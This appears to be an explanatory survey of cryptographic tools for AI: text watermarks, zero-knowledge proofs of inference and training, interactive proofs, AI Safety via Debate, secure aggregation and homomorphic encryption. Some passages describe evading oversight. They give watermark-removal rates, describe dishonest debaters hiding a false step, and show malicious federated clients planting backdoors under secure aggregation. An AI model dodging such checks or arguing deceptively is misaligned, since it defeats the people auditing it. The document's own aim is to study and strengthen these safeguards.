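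Google was the first to use a text watermark widely, adding SynthID-Text to Gemini in 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. It draws many candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. A keyed function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, the higher number wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners meet in the next round, which uses new numbers, and the last one left becomes the next token. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have more 1s than expected by chance. When two tokens are equally likely, a single round raises the expected share of 1s from 50% to 62.5%, and further rounds add to the evidence.

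Other companies followed because of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. The rule covers text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. The methods must be effective, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, so the Act does not require the strong watermark that the theorem rules out. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California also passed a marking requirement, but it exempts text.

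Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude and applies it worldwide because it cannot yet reliably limit the watermark to one region. In November it extended the watermark to four older models, though New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) reports that these carry it only if developers keep the default sampling settings.

OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, in October. It is on by default for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and developers elsewhere can switch it on. The scheme uses a key to sort the vocabulary into groups and prepare several tables of probabilities that average out to the model's own. If two groups are equally likely, one table might give them 70% and 30% and another 30% and 70%. The scheme uses the key to pick a table, and the model samples from it with fresh randomness, so it can still give different answers to the same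 prompt.

That randomness can make the mark harder to find. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compared the best possible detectors for textGrain and for Aaronson's scheme. For a 10,000-token text in which the model was 99% sure of each token, their formulas imply that Aaronson's mark could remain detectable until edits had spoiled almost 90% of the positions, while textGrain would be at the limit of detection before any edits. The formulas describe trends for very long texts, so these figures are only a rough guide. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace textGrain's lower detectability to its small, fixed number of tables, and they show that another scheme could preserve just as much randomness and remain detectable. In OpenAI's own tests, textGrain "matched or exceeded" alternatives such as SynthID, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a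 digital watermark to text and code*.

SynthID-Text and textGrain both keep the main ideas of the theory. They use a keyed pseudorandom function, leave the probabilities for a single answer unchanged, and detect the watermark without the prompt or the model. Watermarking also seems to preserve quality in practice. Anthropic cites a test in which Google watermarked part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

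Neither scheme guarantees that its watermark stays undetectable under repeated queries. The keyed numbers depend on the previous few tokens, so the same phrase always biases the choice of the next word in the same way. Someone who collected thousands of answers to one prompt could in principle notice this. Anthropic says readers cannot tell marked text from unmarked text, which is weaker than the property Christ, Gunn and Zamir defined.

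The error rates are also no longer negligible. OpenAI set its detector to flag 1% of unmarked passages. ASCII.jp's *AIが書いた文章はバレるのか？* (2026) reports that the detector then caught about 80% of marked 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% rate implies that the average scores of marked and unmarked text are about four standard deviations apart, compared with ten in the ideal case. In a separate test with 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

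At this setting, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them. A stricter threshold that allowed one false alarm in 10,000 would cut detection of the 400-token passages from 95% to about 60%, using the same normal approximation. Even a correctly detected watermark doesn't prove that AI wrote the essay, since Claude also watermarks text that it has only translated or heavily edited.

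Anthropic attaches a digitally signed note to image files under an industry standard called C2PA. The signature is a more traditional use of cryptography. Nobody can forge it without the signing key, but a screenshot of the image won't include it. Google and OpenAI also put a SynthID watermark in the image itself. SynthID relies on trained neural networks rather than pseudorandom codes, which are still a research method.

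Anthropic and OpenAI currently let only approved organisations, such as researchers and regulators, use their text detectors. Restricting access helps security, because an attacker who can use a detector freely can keep editing a text until it passes, but it also prevents a student accused of using AI from repeating the test. Simon Cole, a criminologist who studies forensic science, told New University that courts should demand independent evidence of a detector's accuracy, and that companies may refuse to disclose the algorithm by calling it a trade secret. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026, but only for images, video and audio.

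## Building with proofs: checking training, inference and answers

A watermark can show that a company's software generated a text, but not which of the company's models generated it. Qu, Sun and colleagues warn in *zkGPT* that a provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one its customers pay for. Outsiders also have to trust a developer's account of how it trained a model.

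In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks random questions and tolerates a tiny probability of error, which lets it do far less work than the prover. A proof system is *sound* if no prover can get a false statement accepted except with that tiny probability. It is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so a company could prove a claim about a model without revealing the model.

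### A cheap check for matrix products

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s checks a product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose a server claims that AB = C. The client picks a random vector r, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If the matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, each of these three products takes 4,096² multiplications, so the whole test takes about 50 million, compared with about 69 billion (4,096³) for schoolbook matrix multiplication.

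For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (3, 5), the client gets Br = (45, 61) and A(Br) = (167, 379). Cr is (167, 384), so the client rejects C.

The check multiplies the error of 1 by 5, the second entry of r, so the client would miss the error only if that entry were 0. Several errors in C could cancel out, but r always has an entry for which at most one value makes this happen once the other entries are fixed. A client that calculates modulo a prime near two billion, and draws each entry of r at random from all the remainders, therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most one in two billion.

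The server has to send C before it receives r. If it had received r = (3, 5) first, it could have returned (48, 47) as the second row, because 48 × 3 + 47 × 5 is also 379.

### From one check to a proof about a hidden model

Freivalds' client has to read all three matrices, but the weights of a commercial model are secret and may number in the hundreds of billions. With the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1990, the verifier needs to know only a few numbers.

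For example, a prover might claim that the dot product of the vectors (2, 3) and (4, 5) is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. At x = 0 and x = 1, the line 2 + x has the values 2 and 3, and the line 4 + x has the values 4 and 5. The prover sends the polynomial (2 + x)(4 + x) = x² + 6x + 8. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and checks that the polynomial's value at 10, which is 168, equals 12 × 14, the product of the two lines' values at 10.

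A prover that claims 24 has to send a different polynomial, such as x² + 7x + 8, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24. At x = 10, this polynomial equals 178 instead of 168. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so checking a random point almost always exposes the false claim.

Vectors with 4,096 entries need 12 variables instead of one, since 2^12 = 4,096, so the protocol takes 12 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, and the verifier replaces that variable with a random number. According to *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026), the first false polynomial passes its check with probability at most d/q, where d is the degree and q is the number of values the verifier can choose from. With q near two billion and 12 rounds of degree 2, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most about one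 in 90 million. A q of this size is too small for a proof with hundreds of thousands of rounds, so practical systems draw the random numbers from a much larger set.

To check a matrix product this way, the verifier picks a random combination of C's rows and a random combination of its columns, which reduces the product to a single sum of 4,096 terms. After the 12 rounds, the verifier needs only one number that depends on the layer's weights and one that depends on its inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the second number becomes a claim about that layer. The proof works backwards through the layers until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum developed this method, called GKR, in 2008.

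The number that depends on the weights comes from a commitment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a commitment as a short fingerprint that fixes a large body of data, so that the prover can later open chosen parts but cannot change them. One common method first applies an error-correcting code to the weights, so that changing one weight changes a large share of the encoded list. The prover then applies a hash function, which turns any data into a short, random-looking string, to each entry. It hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. The company publishes this hash once. In each proof, it opens the encoded list at a few random places to support the number it has claimed.

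The original protocol requires a conversation with each verifier. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed this requirement in 1986 by replacing each random number from the verifier with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can then write down the whole conversation alone, and anyone can check it later. Since the prover must still fix each message before computing the next hash, it should not be able to prepare errors that cancel.

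Hiding the model's weights takes further work, because the numbers in an ordinary sum-check proof reveal a little about them. Zero-knowledge versions mask these numbers with random values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a fast system that leaves out the masks, and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. The system is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

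### Proving false statements

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir step usually treat the hash function as truly random. Cryptographers had long known of artificial protocols that are insecure despite such proofs. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a practical attack on a standard proof system of the GKR type, and the attack works for any choice of hash function.

The attack works because a real hash function is a program, so the computation being proved can include it. In a simplified version, the prover commits to a secret input, and the hash of this commitment gives the random number r. The verifier checks a claimed output (y₀, y₁) only through the combination (1 − r)y₀ + r·y₁. The attacker designs a circuit that computes the commitment and its hash, r, and then outputs (r, r − 1). If r is 5, the output is (5, 4), and the combination is −4 × 5 + 5 × 4 = 0.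 The false output (0, 0) gives the same value, so the attacker can "prove" that the circuit produced two zeros.

Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that, for any program and any desired output, an attacker can write a second program that behaves identically and a proof that the new program gives that output. Security therefore depends on a program's code and not just on what it computes.

Proof systems for language models rely heavily on the Fiat–Shamir step. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses it to prove the output of a DeepSeek model. Solberg's bound of 2^−103 on the probability of a false proof assumes that the hash behaves randomly. The attack doesn't break these systems directly, because an ordinary language model would not normally compute the verifier's hash function. The danger is greater when the provider also supplies the circuit, so the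 verifier should use public software to generate it from a published description of the architecture.

An auditor who is online during the proof can avoid the problem by choosing the random numbers themselves. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) offers another solution, a protocol with one question and one answer. It uses private information retrieval, a method for fetching data without showing the server which item you want. However, the protocol's security depends on secrets that the questioner keeps, so the answer doesn't serve as a public proof.

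### What a proof of inference costs

In late 2025, proofs for language models still looked too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter version would take 18 days, at 803 seconds per proof. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems cover a whole answer with one proof.

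The table compares three systems. The figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The other figures come from Solberg, who also describes Anthropic's FlashProve system.

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | one inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | yes |
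| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | no |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | – | yes |

The two systems each ran on a single graphics processor, but of different types, and their proofs cover different statements. A Sable proof covers every token of an answer, the rule for when to stop, and any random choices. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the text so far. FlashProve also does not check random choices or detect when the provider has cut an answer short.

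In August 2026, the company Attestable announced faster proofs. Xia and colleagues list its figures as 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. Attestable calls these alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

Sable's 4,096-token proof takes 50 times as long as the inference and costs about 6 cents at public prices for computing time. That is affordable for an auditor who checks a sample of answers, but expensive for a chatbot that would need a proof for every message. Proofs also make sense when a model's output triggers a large payment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lending platform Qiro attaches proofs to its credit-risk scores so that investors can check that the agreed model produced each score.

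### Whole numbers, lookups and rounding

Most of these proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime, so the prover has to replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sums modulo a prime wrap around, so a proof modulo 17 would still pass if the prover claimed a sum of 3 when the true sum was 20. Sable uses a prime of about 2^31, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, about a quarter of that. Solberg had to add a proof for every step showing that its values stay in range. Older systems avoid wrap-around by using primes of about 256 bits, but a processor then has to carry out each multiplication as many smaller ones.

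Between the matrix products, a network applies functions that are awkward to write as polynomials. Softmax, for instance, uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Provers usually put all valid input-output pairs in a public table, then prove that every pair they used is in it.

Small primes also cause a problem here. The proof counts how often each pair occurs modulo the prime p, so a false pair that occurs exactly p times counts as zero. Sable's 4,096-token proof contains 108 billion lookups, about 50 times its prime, so a false pair could go undetected this way. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups.

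Functions such as softmax now take longer to prove than multiplication by the weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the main operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for a 512-token text. Multiplication by the weights accounts for only 4 to 6 seconds of this, while softmax takes more than half. Storing the weights with fewer bits makes ordinary inference more efficient but hardly reduces proving time. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), going from 16 bits to 8 reduced the proving time for the smallest GPT-2 model only from 104.5 to 102.7 seconds.

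The whole-number version is also less accurate. On Wikipedia articles, Sable's most likely next token differed from the original model's at 14% of positions. Test scores changed less, falling from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Solberg found that more precise numbers in one part of the attention layers would recover about a third of the lost prediction quality, but would increase proving time by an estimated 30% to 68%.

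Hardware adds another difficulty, because the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of addition. If we round every result to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 when added from left to right but 101 from right to left. The order varies with the graphics processor and with how many requests it handles at once. If a small difference changes one token, every later token can change as well. An honest provider might therefore be unable to prove an answer that its ordinary software gave.

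Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that existing proofs cover a whole-number version of the model rather than the one customers use. Solberg proposes serving customers the whole-number version too, which avoids the objection but gives them a less accurate model. Song suggests leaving the ordinary software unchanged, recording its intermediate results, and proving that a random sample of them is correct within normal rounding error.

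Sampling weakens the guarantee. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. If more than half is wrong, the probability that a sample of 105 pieces misses every error is below 2^−105. The hash chooses the sample, so a provider can keep making small changes until it gets a sample that misses the errors, but even with 2^64 attempts its chance of success is only about 2^−41.

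Das and colleagues instead changed the proof system so that both sides can use approximate numbers. Adding a tolerance to each check of the GKR protocol would not be enough. Modulo a prime, a false polynomial is rarely right at a random point, but over the real or complex numbers it can be nearly right at many points, and a cheater could shrink the error a little in every round. They bound this effect by choosing every random point from the unit circle in the complex plane, and they set the tolerances layer by layer, starting from the input. The protocol accepts outputs very close to the exact result and, with high probability, rejects those far from it. The result is theoretical so far, and nobody has reported proving times for a language model.

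Statistical checks are much faster but less secure. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the provider commits to all the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client checks one random path through the network in 12 milliseconds. Allen and colleagues explain that such checks can catch a provider that runs a different model, but security against a provider that fabricates the intermediate results is still an open problem. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and tolerates differences between chips, but its verifier needs the model. Trusted hardware, discussed in the next section, can also certify a computation, if the client trusts the manufacturer.

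### Proofs of training

Training repeats the same kind of computation many thousands of times, with extra steps to calculate the gradients and update the weights. The table below uses figures that Liang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues collected.

| System | What one proof covers | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | one training step | image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 328 s | 9 kB | 6 ms |
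| Kaizen | one training step | image classifier, 10.1 million | 882 s | 1.6 MB | 130 ms |
| VeriLoRA | one fine-tuning step of a small added part | language models, 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s | – | – |
| Confidential-DPproof | a private training run | logistic regression, 41,000 | 100 hours | none (interactive) | 100 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | one evaluation of a finished model | language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB | under 0.5 s |

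At Kaizen's rate, proving 10,000 training steps would take 102 days. VeriLoRA handles far larger models because most of their weights stay fixed, but proving a step still takes about a thousand times as long as running it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it allocates a total of 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory per step, and fits on one processor only by working through the layers one at a time. Some systems are faster for small networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites zkDL, which needs less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters.

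Confidential-DPproof can confirm a claimed epsilon, which privacy audits cannot do. It proves that the trainer clipped every gradient and added the right noise, without revealing the data. The training method itself can't stay secret, though, since the verifier has to know which steps the proof is supposed to cover. (An informal scheme called "proof-of-learning", in which trainers keep records of their progress, is much cheaper, but attackers broke it, as a later section describes.)

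Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove every training step by having the trainer prove only how well the finished model predicts a set of test texts. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. As with Freivalds' test, the order matters, because a trainer who knew the texts in advance could tune the model to them. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training took. The auditor learns how well the model predicts those texts, but not which data it was trained on. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a proof as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, origin or fitness for a purpose.

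None of the proofs described so far shows that a model is accurate or that its answers are correct. An inference proof shows that the committed model gave a particular output for a particular prompt. If the model misdiagnoses a patient, the proof is still valid. A proof of training likewise doesn't reveal that somebody poisoned the data before the trainer committed to it. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan therefore look for proofs of two other claims: that a model is about as accurate as possible, and that a particular answer is correct.

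### Verifying accuracy with less data

Suppose a firm trains a classifier for a hospital, and the classifier is right 70% of the time. The hospital can confirm this figure to within two percentage points, with 99% confidence, by testing the classifier on about 6,600 random patients. But it can't tell from this test whether the firm did a poor job or the data are too noisy for anyone to do better.

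In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff adapted Valiant's definition of learning to a verifier that exchanges messages with an untrusted prover. If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, obtain a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above the lowest error in a given class. If the prover is dishonest, the probability that the verifier accepts a worse hypothesis must be at most δ, whatever the prover does. The verifier should also need less or cheaper data than it would need to learn the hypothesis alone.

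For some classes of classifiers, verification takes fewer random examples than learning. One such class consists of classifiers on a line that answer "yes" inside up to d intervals and "no" elsewhere. Learning the best one takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but Saachi Mutreja and Shafer showed in 2022, with an improved protocol, that verification takes a number proportional to the square root of d. For 10,000 intervals, this reduces the amount of data by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. The reduction is possible because checking a description of the data takes fewer examples than working one out.

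A second protocol lets the verifier use data that is easier to collect. In the parity problem from the section on hardness assumptions, finding the secret positions from noisy random examples seems infeasible, but it is easy for someone who can ask for the label of any input. Goldwasser and colleagues gave only the prover this ability. The verifier asks the prover for labels, and hides among its questions some random examples whose labels it already knows. A prover that lies often is likely to give a wrong label for one of these examples. The protocol covers all functions that a small number of parities can describe.

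However, verification doesn't always take fewer examples than learning. The same paper constructs a class for which it takes as many, up to a logarithmic factor. The positive results also don't extend to language models, since they concern simple classes and assume that the verifier's examples come from the same distribution as the cases the classifier will face.

### Models that prove their answers

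In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum proposed training a model to convince a fixed verification algorithm that each of its answers is correct. The model has to succeed on most inputs from some distribution, but soundness must hold for every input, meaning that the verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability no matter how the model behaves. The user has to trust only the verifier, which can be a short program.

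Their experiment had a model find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 252 and 198, the model should answer 18 and give 4 and −5 as a proof. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The equation means that any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000. Ordinary training produced a model that almost always gave the right answer but couldn't prove it. They then tried three ways to teach it proofs:

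- Training on examples of accepted proofs, which they call transcript learning, led to a valid proof for 60.3% of inputs.
- Reinforcement learning after that, with a reward whenever the verifier accepted, raised the figure to 78.3%.
- Transcript learning with the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm included in the examples reached 96.0%.

In the remaining 4% of cases the user gets no valid proof, and knows not to rely on the answer.

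Reinforcement learning against a verifier is now common practice, but it needs some initial success, because a model that never convinces the verifier never gets a reward. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list related methods for medical multiple-choice questions, computer vision and robotics. One of them uses the language model itself as the verifier, which removes the guarantee because the model may accept its own mistakes. Nobody has a verification algorithm for many other questions, such as whether an essay is fair or a plan is safe.

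### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two models argue such questions in front of a human judge. Complexity theorists had already studied games between two competing provers. A polynomial-time judge can verify answers to any problem in NP if a single prover hands over a proof. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

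Adi Shamir proved in 1990, using the sum-check protocol, that one prover is also enough for PSPACE if the verifier asks random questions. But that protocol works only if someone can write the whole problem as polynomials, which nobody can do for human judgement. A debate requires only that the judge can decide a small final point.

Blockchains already settle some disputes in a similar way. Allen and colleagues describe systems in which two parties who disagree about a long computation each commit to all of its intermediate states. A referee asks both for the middle state. If the two states match, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The referee then repeats the question on that half. After 20 questions, a dispute about a million steps narrows to one step, which the referee runs itself.

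A serious weakness of the 2018 theorem was that the honest debater might need exponential time. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras fixed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) for questions that a person could answer by following written instructions for a very long time and consulting human judgement along the way. In the simplest version, one debater writes down every step, the other points to one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does little more work than carrying out the instructions once, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Their theorem assumes that such instructions exist and that the judge is right about single steps. If the judgements are partly random, it also assumes that small changes in their probabilities don't change the final answer much.

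Often nobody can write down all the steps, so the debaters have to break a claim into smaller claims as they go. A dishonest debater can then construct an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false, so that neither side can find the false one. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot show which step is false.

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate to deal with this. The prover breaks the claim into parts, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover must then choose a part whose probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues there. The estimator can doubt the whole claim without finding the flaw. For example, if it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a probability of 99.9%, the probability that all of them are true is only 37%. Like the predictor in outcome indistinguishability, it only has to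 give probabilities that its opponent cannot show to be wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes to the probabilities of its parts change the probability of its conclusion only slightly. The 1,000-step argument is not stable. If each step had a probability of 99.99% instead, the probability of the conclusion would be 90%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover long arguments that depend on every step, unless the debater can find a stable argument for the same claim.

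The theorems also assume that debaters play well and that judges get the last small question right. Only experiments can show whether trained models and real people come close to this. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used language models weaker than the debaters as judges. They also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

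## Building with encrypted computation: private training and inference

A proof of inference can convince a patient that a medical chatbot ran the right model, but the company that runs the model still reads the patient's questions. Hospitals face the same problem when they want to train a shared model without sharing their records. Three main methods keep data hidden from the owner of the computer that processes it, and they differ in what the user has to trust and how much overhead they add.

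With homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts the data, the server computes on the encrypted data, and only the client can decrypt the result. Regev's cipher allows addition. In the toy version with q = 17 and the secret (3, 5), the ciphertext (6, 12; 2) encrypts 1. Adding it to itself modulo 17 gives (12, 7; 4). The owner computes 12 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 71, or 3 modulo 17, and subtracts this from 4. The result, 1, is close to 0, so the sum decrypts to 0, the last bit of 1 + 1. The errors also add up, and multiplication makes them grow much faster. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way to refresh a ciphertext without decrypting it, called bootstrapping, which allows computations of any length. The client has to trust only a hardness assumption, usually a variant of LWE, but the server has to do far more work.

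Secure multi-party computation splits the data instead. Two servers could hold 12 and 57 as shares of the secret number 5, since 12 + 57 leaves remainder 5 modulo 64. Each share alone is a random number. The servers can add secrets by adding their shares, but to multiply two secrets they have to exchange messages. In Donald Beaver's 1991 method, they use up a random triple prepared in advance, such as 2, 3 and their product 6, which they also hold as shares. To multiply 5 by 7, they reveal the differences 5 − 2 = 3 and 7 − 3 = 4, which look random, and compute 6 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 35 on their shares. The client has to trust the servers not to pool their shares, and the main overhead is network traffic.

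Trusted hardware decrypts the data only inside a protected part of the processor. Allen and colleagues describe these trusted execution environments as modules that isolate a program and can certify that it produced a given output. The program runs at almost normal speed, but the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody with access to the machine can bypass the protection.

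### Adding up updates in secret

In federated learning, many phones train a model on their own data and send only the changes to a server, which averages them. These changes can reveal a lot about the data, and in some experiments attackers have reconstructed training images from them. But the server needs only the sum of the changes, and in 2017 Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published secure aggregation, a multi-party protocol that computes this sum and nothing else. According to the *Flamingo* paper (2023), which describes a later protocol of the same kind, the idea comes from DC networks, an older method for sending anonymous messages.

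Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a random mask modulo 32: 4 for Ann and Ben, 10 for Ann and Cleo, and 3 for Ben and Cleo. The first person in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it:

- Ann sends 5 + 4 + 10 = 19.
- Ben sends 7 − 4 + 3 = 6.
- Cleo sends 9 − 10 − 3 = −4, which is 28 modulo 32.

The server adds 19, 6 and 28 to get 53, or 21 modulo 32. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. Any three numbers that add up to 21 could have produced the same messages, so the server learns only the sum.

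A real update contains millions of numbers, and exchanging a mask for each would take too much communication. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) presents an early version of the protocol, in which each pair of users agrees on one short secret and expands it into the masks with a pseudorandom generator.

Phones also lose their connection. If Cleo drops out before sending anything, the server has 19 + 6 = 25, which still includes her masks of 10 and 3. Each client therefore gives the others shares of its secrets at the start. If enough clients remain, they can combine their shares to reveal Cleo's masks, and the server subtracts 13 to get 12, the sum for Ann and Ben. But if Cleo was only slow, her 28 may arrive later, and the server could then add 13 to recover her value, 9. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask. If Cleo's is 6,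 she sends 2 instead of 28, and adding 13 gives the server only 15. For each client, the server may ask for either the pairwise masks or the private mask, and honest clients never reveal both.

A group of 1,000 clients has 499,500 pairs, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies reconstructing masks after clients drop out as a major bottleneck. Later versions of the protocol pair each client with only some of the others. The extra traffic is modest. With about a thousand clients sending a million 16-bit numbers each, Bonawitz and colleagues needed 1.73 times as much communication as sending the data openly. Google has used the protocol to train language models for Gboard, its phone keyboard.

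The sum itself can still reveal a client's value. If Ann and Ben work with the server, they can subtract their own numbers from 21 to get Cleo's. If all three values stay the same and Cleo misses the next round, the difference between the two sums, 21 and 12, also reveals her 9. In 2022 Dario Pasquini and colleagues described a more active attack, in which a dishonest server sends all clients but one a model that makes their updates zero, so the sum equals the remaining client's update. Adding noise for differential privacy limits what any sum can reveal.

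Hiding the updates also helps malicious clients. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that a client can submit any harmful update, because the server never sees individual updates. Clients can attach zero-knowledge proofs that their updates are not too large, but a small update can still plant a backdoor.

Secure aggregation works well because it only requires addition, but encrypting the whole training process is much harder. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan outline a version in which the training algorithm runs on encrypted data, and then several people, each with a share of the key, decrypt only the finished model. They describe private fine-tuning of general language models as a scaling challenge.

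### Changing the network, then the protocol

In private inference, the bottleneck is different. It is the activation function that most networks apply between layers. Homomorphic encryption provides addition and multiplication, which are enough for a network's weighted sums. But these operations can only compute polynomials, and no polynomial exactly matches an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

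In 2016 Ran Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues at Microsoft changed the neural network to fit the encryption. Their CryptoNets used x² as the activation function and recognised encrypted handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. Processing took 250 seconds, whether for one image or a batch of 4,096. Squaring also works badly in deep networks, because ten successive squarings turn 1.5 into a number with 181 digits before the decimal point.

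Two years later, Chiraag Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Anantha Chandrakasan kept the ordinary activation function and changed the protocol instead. Their system, Gazelle, handles each layer as follows:

1. The client encrypts the layer's input, and the server computes the weighted sums on the encrypted numbers.
2. The server adds a random mask to each sum and returns the result. If a sum is −4 and the mask is 10, the client decrypts 6.
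3. The two run a garbled circuit, in which one party scrambles the truth table of every logic gate so that the other can evaluate the circuit once without learning the values inside. The circuit takes the 6 and the 10, computes max(0, 6 − 10) = 0, and hides the answer under a new mask.
4. The client encrypts its share for the next layer.

Gazelle needs no bootstrapping because every layer starts with a fresh ciphertext. Its online phase was about a thousand times faster than CryptoNets, but the client must exchange data with the server at every layer.

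### Encryption that makes rounding errors

Machine learning also changed homomorphic encryption. Earlier schemes computed exactly on whole numbers, which suits neural networks poorly because decimals must be stored as scaled whole numbers that get longer with each multiplication. Suppose we store 1.50 and 2.25 as 150 and 225. Their product is 33,750, which represents 3.3750 and has four decimal places. Each squaring doubles the number of decimal places, so squaring 1.50 five times gives a number with 64. CryptoNets needed room for whole numbers of about 80 bits, although its inputs and weights had only a few bits of precision.

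In 2017 Jung Hee Cheon, Andrey Kim, Miran Kim and Yongsoo Song proposed a scheme for approximate numbers, now called CKKS after their initials. Encryption based on LWE always adds small errors. Exact schemes keep these errors separate from the message so that decryption can remove them, while CKKS treats them as ordinary rounding errors. In the example, the encrypted values might be 151 and 223, whose product is 33,673. The scheme then divides by 100 and rounds to 337, which represents 3.37 instead of 3.375. Neural networks tolerate errors of this size, since they normally run on rounded numbers.

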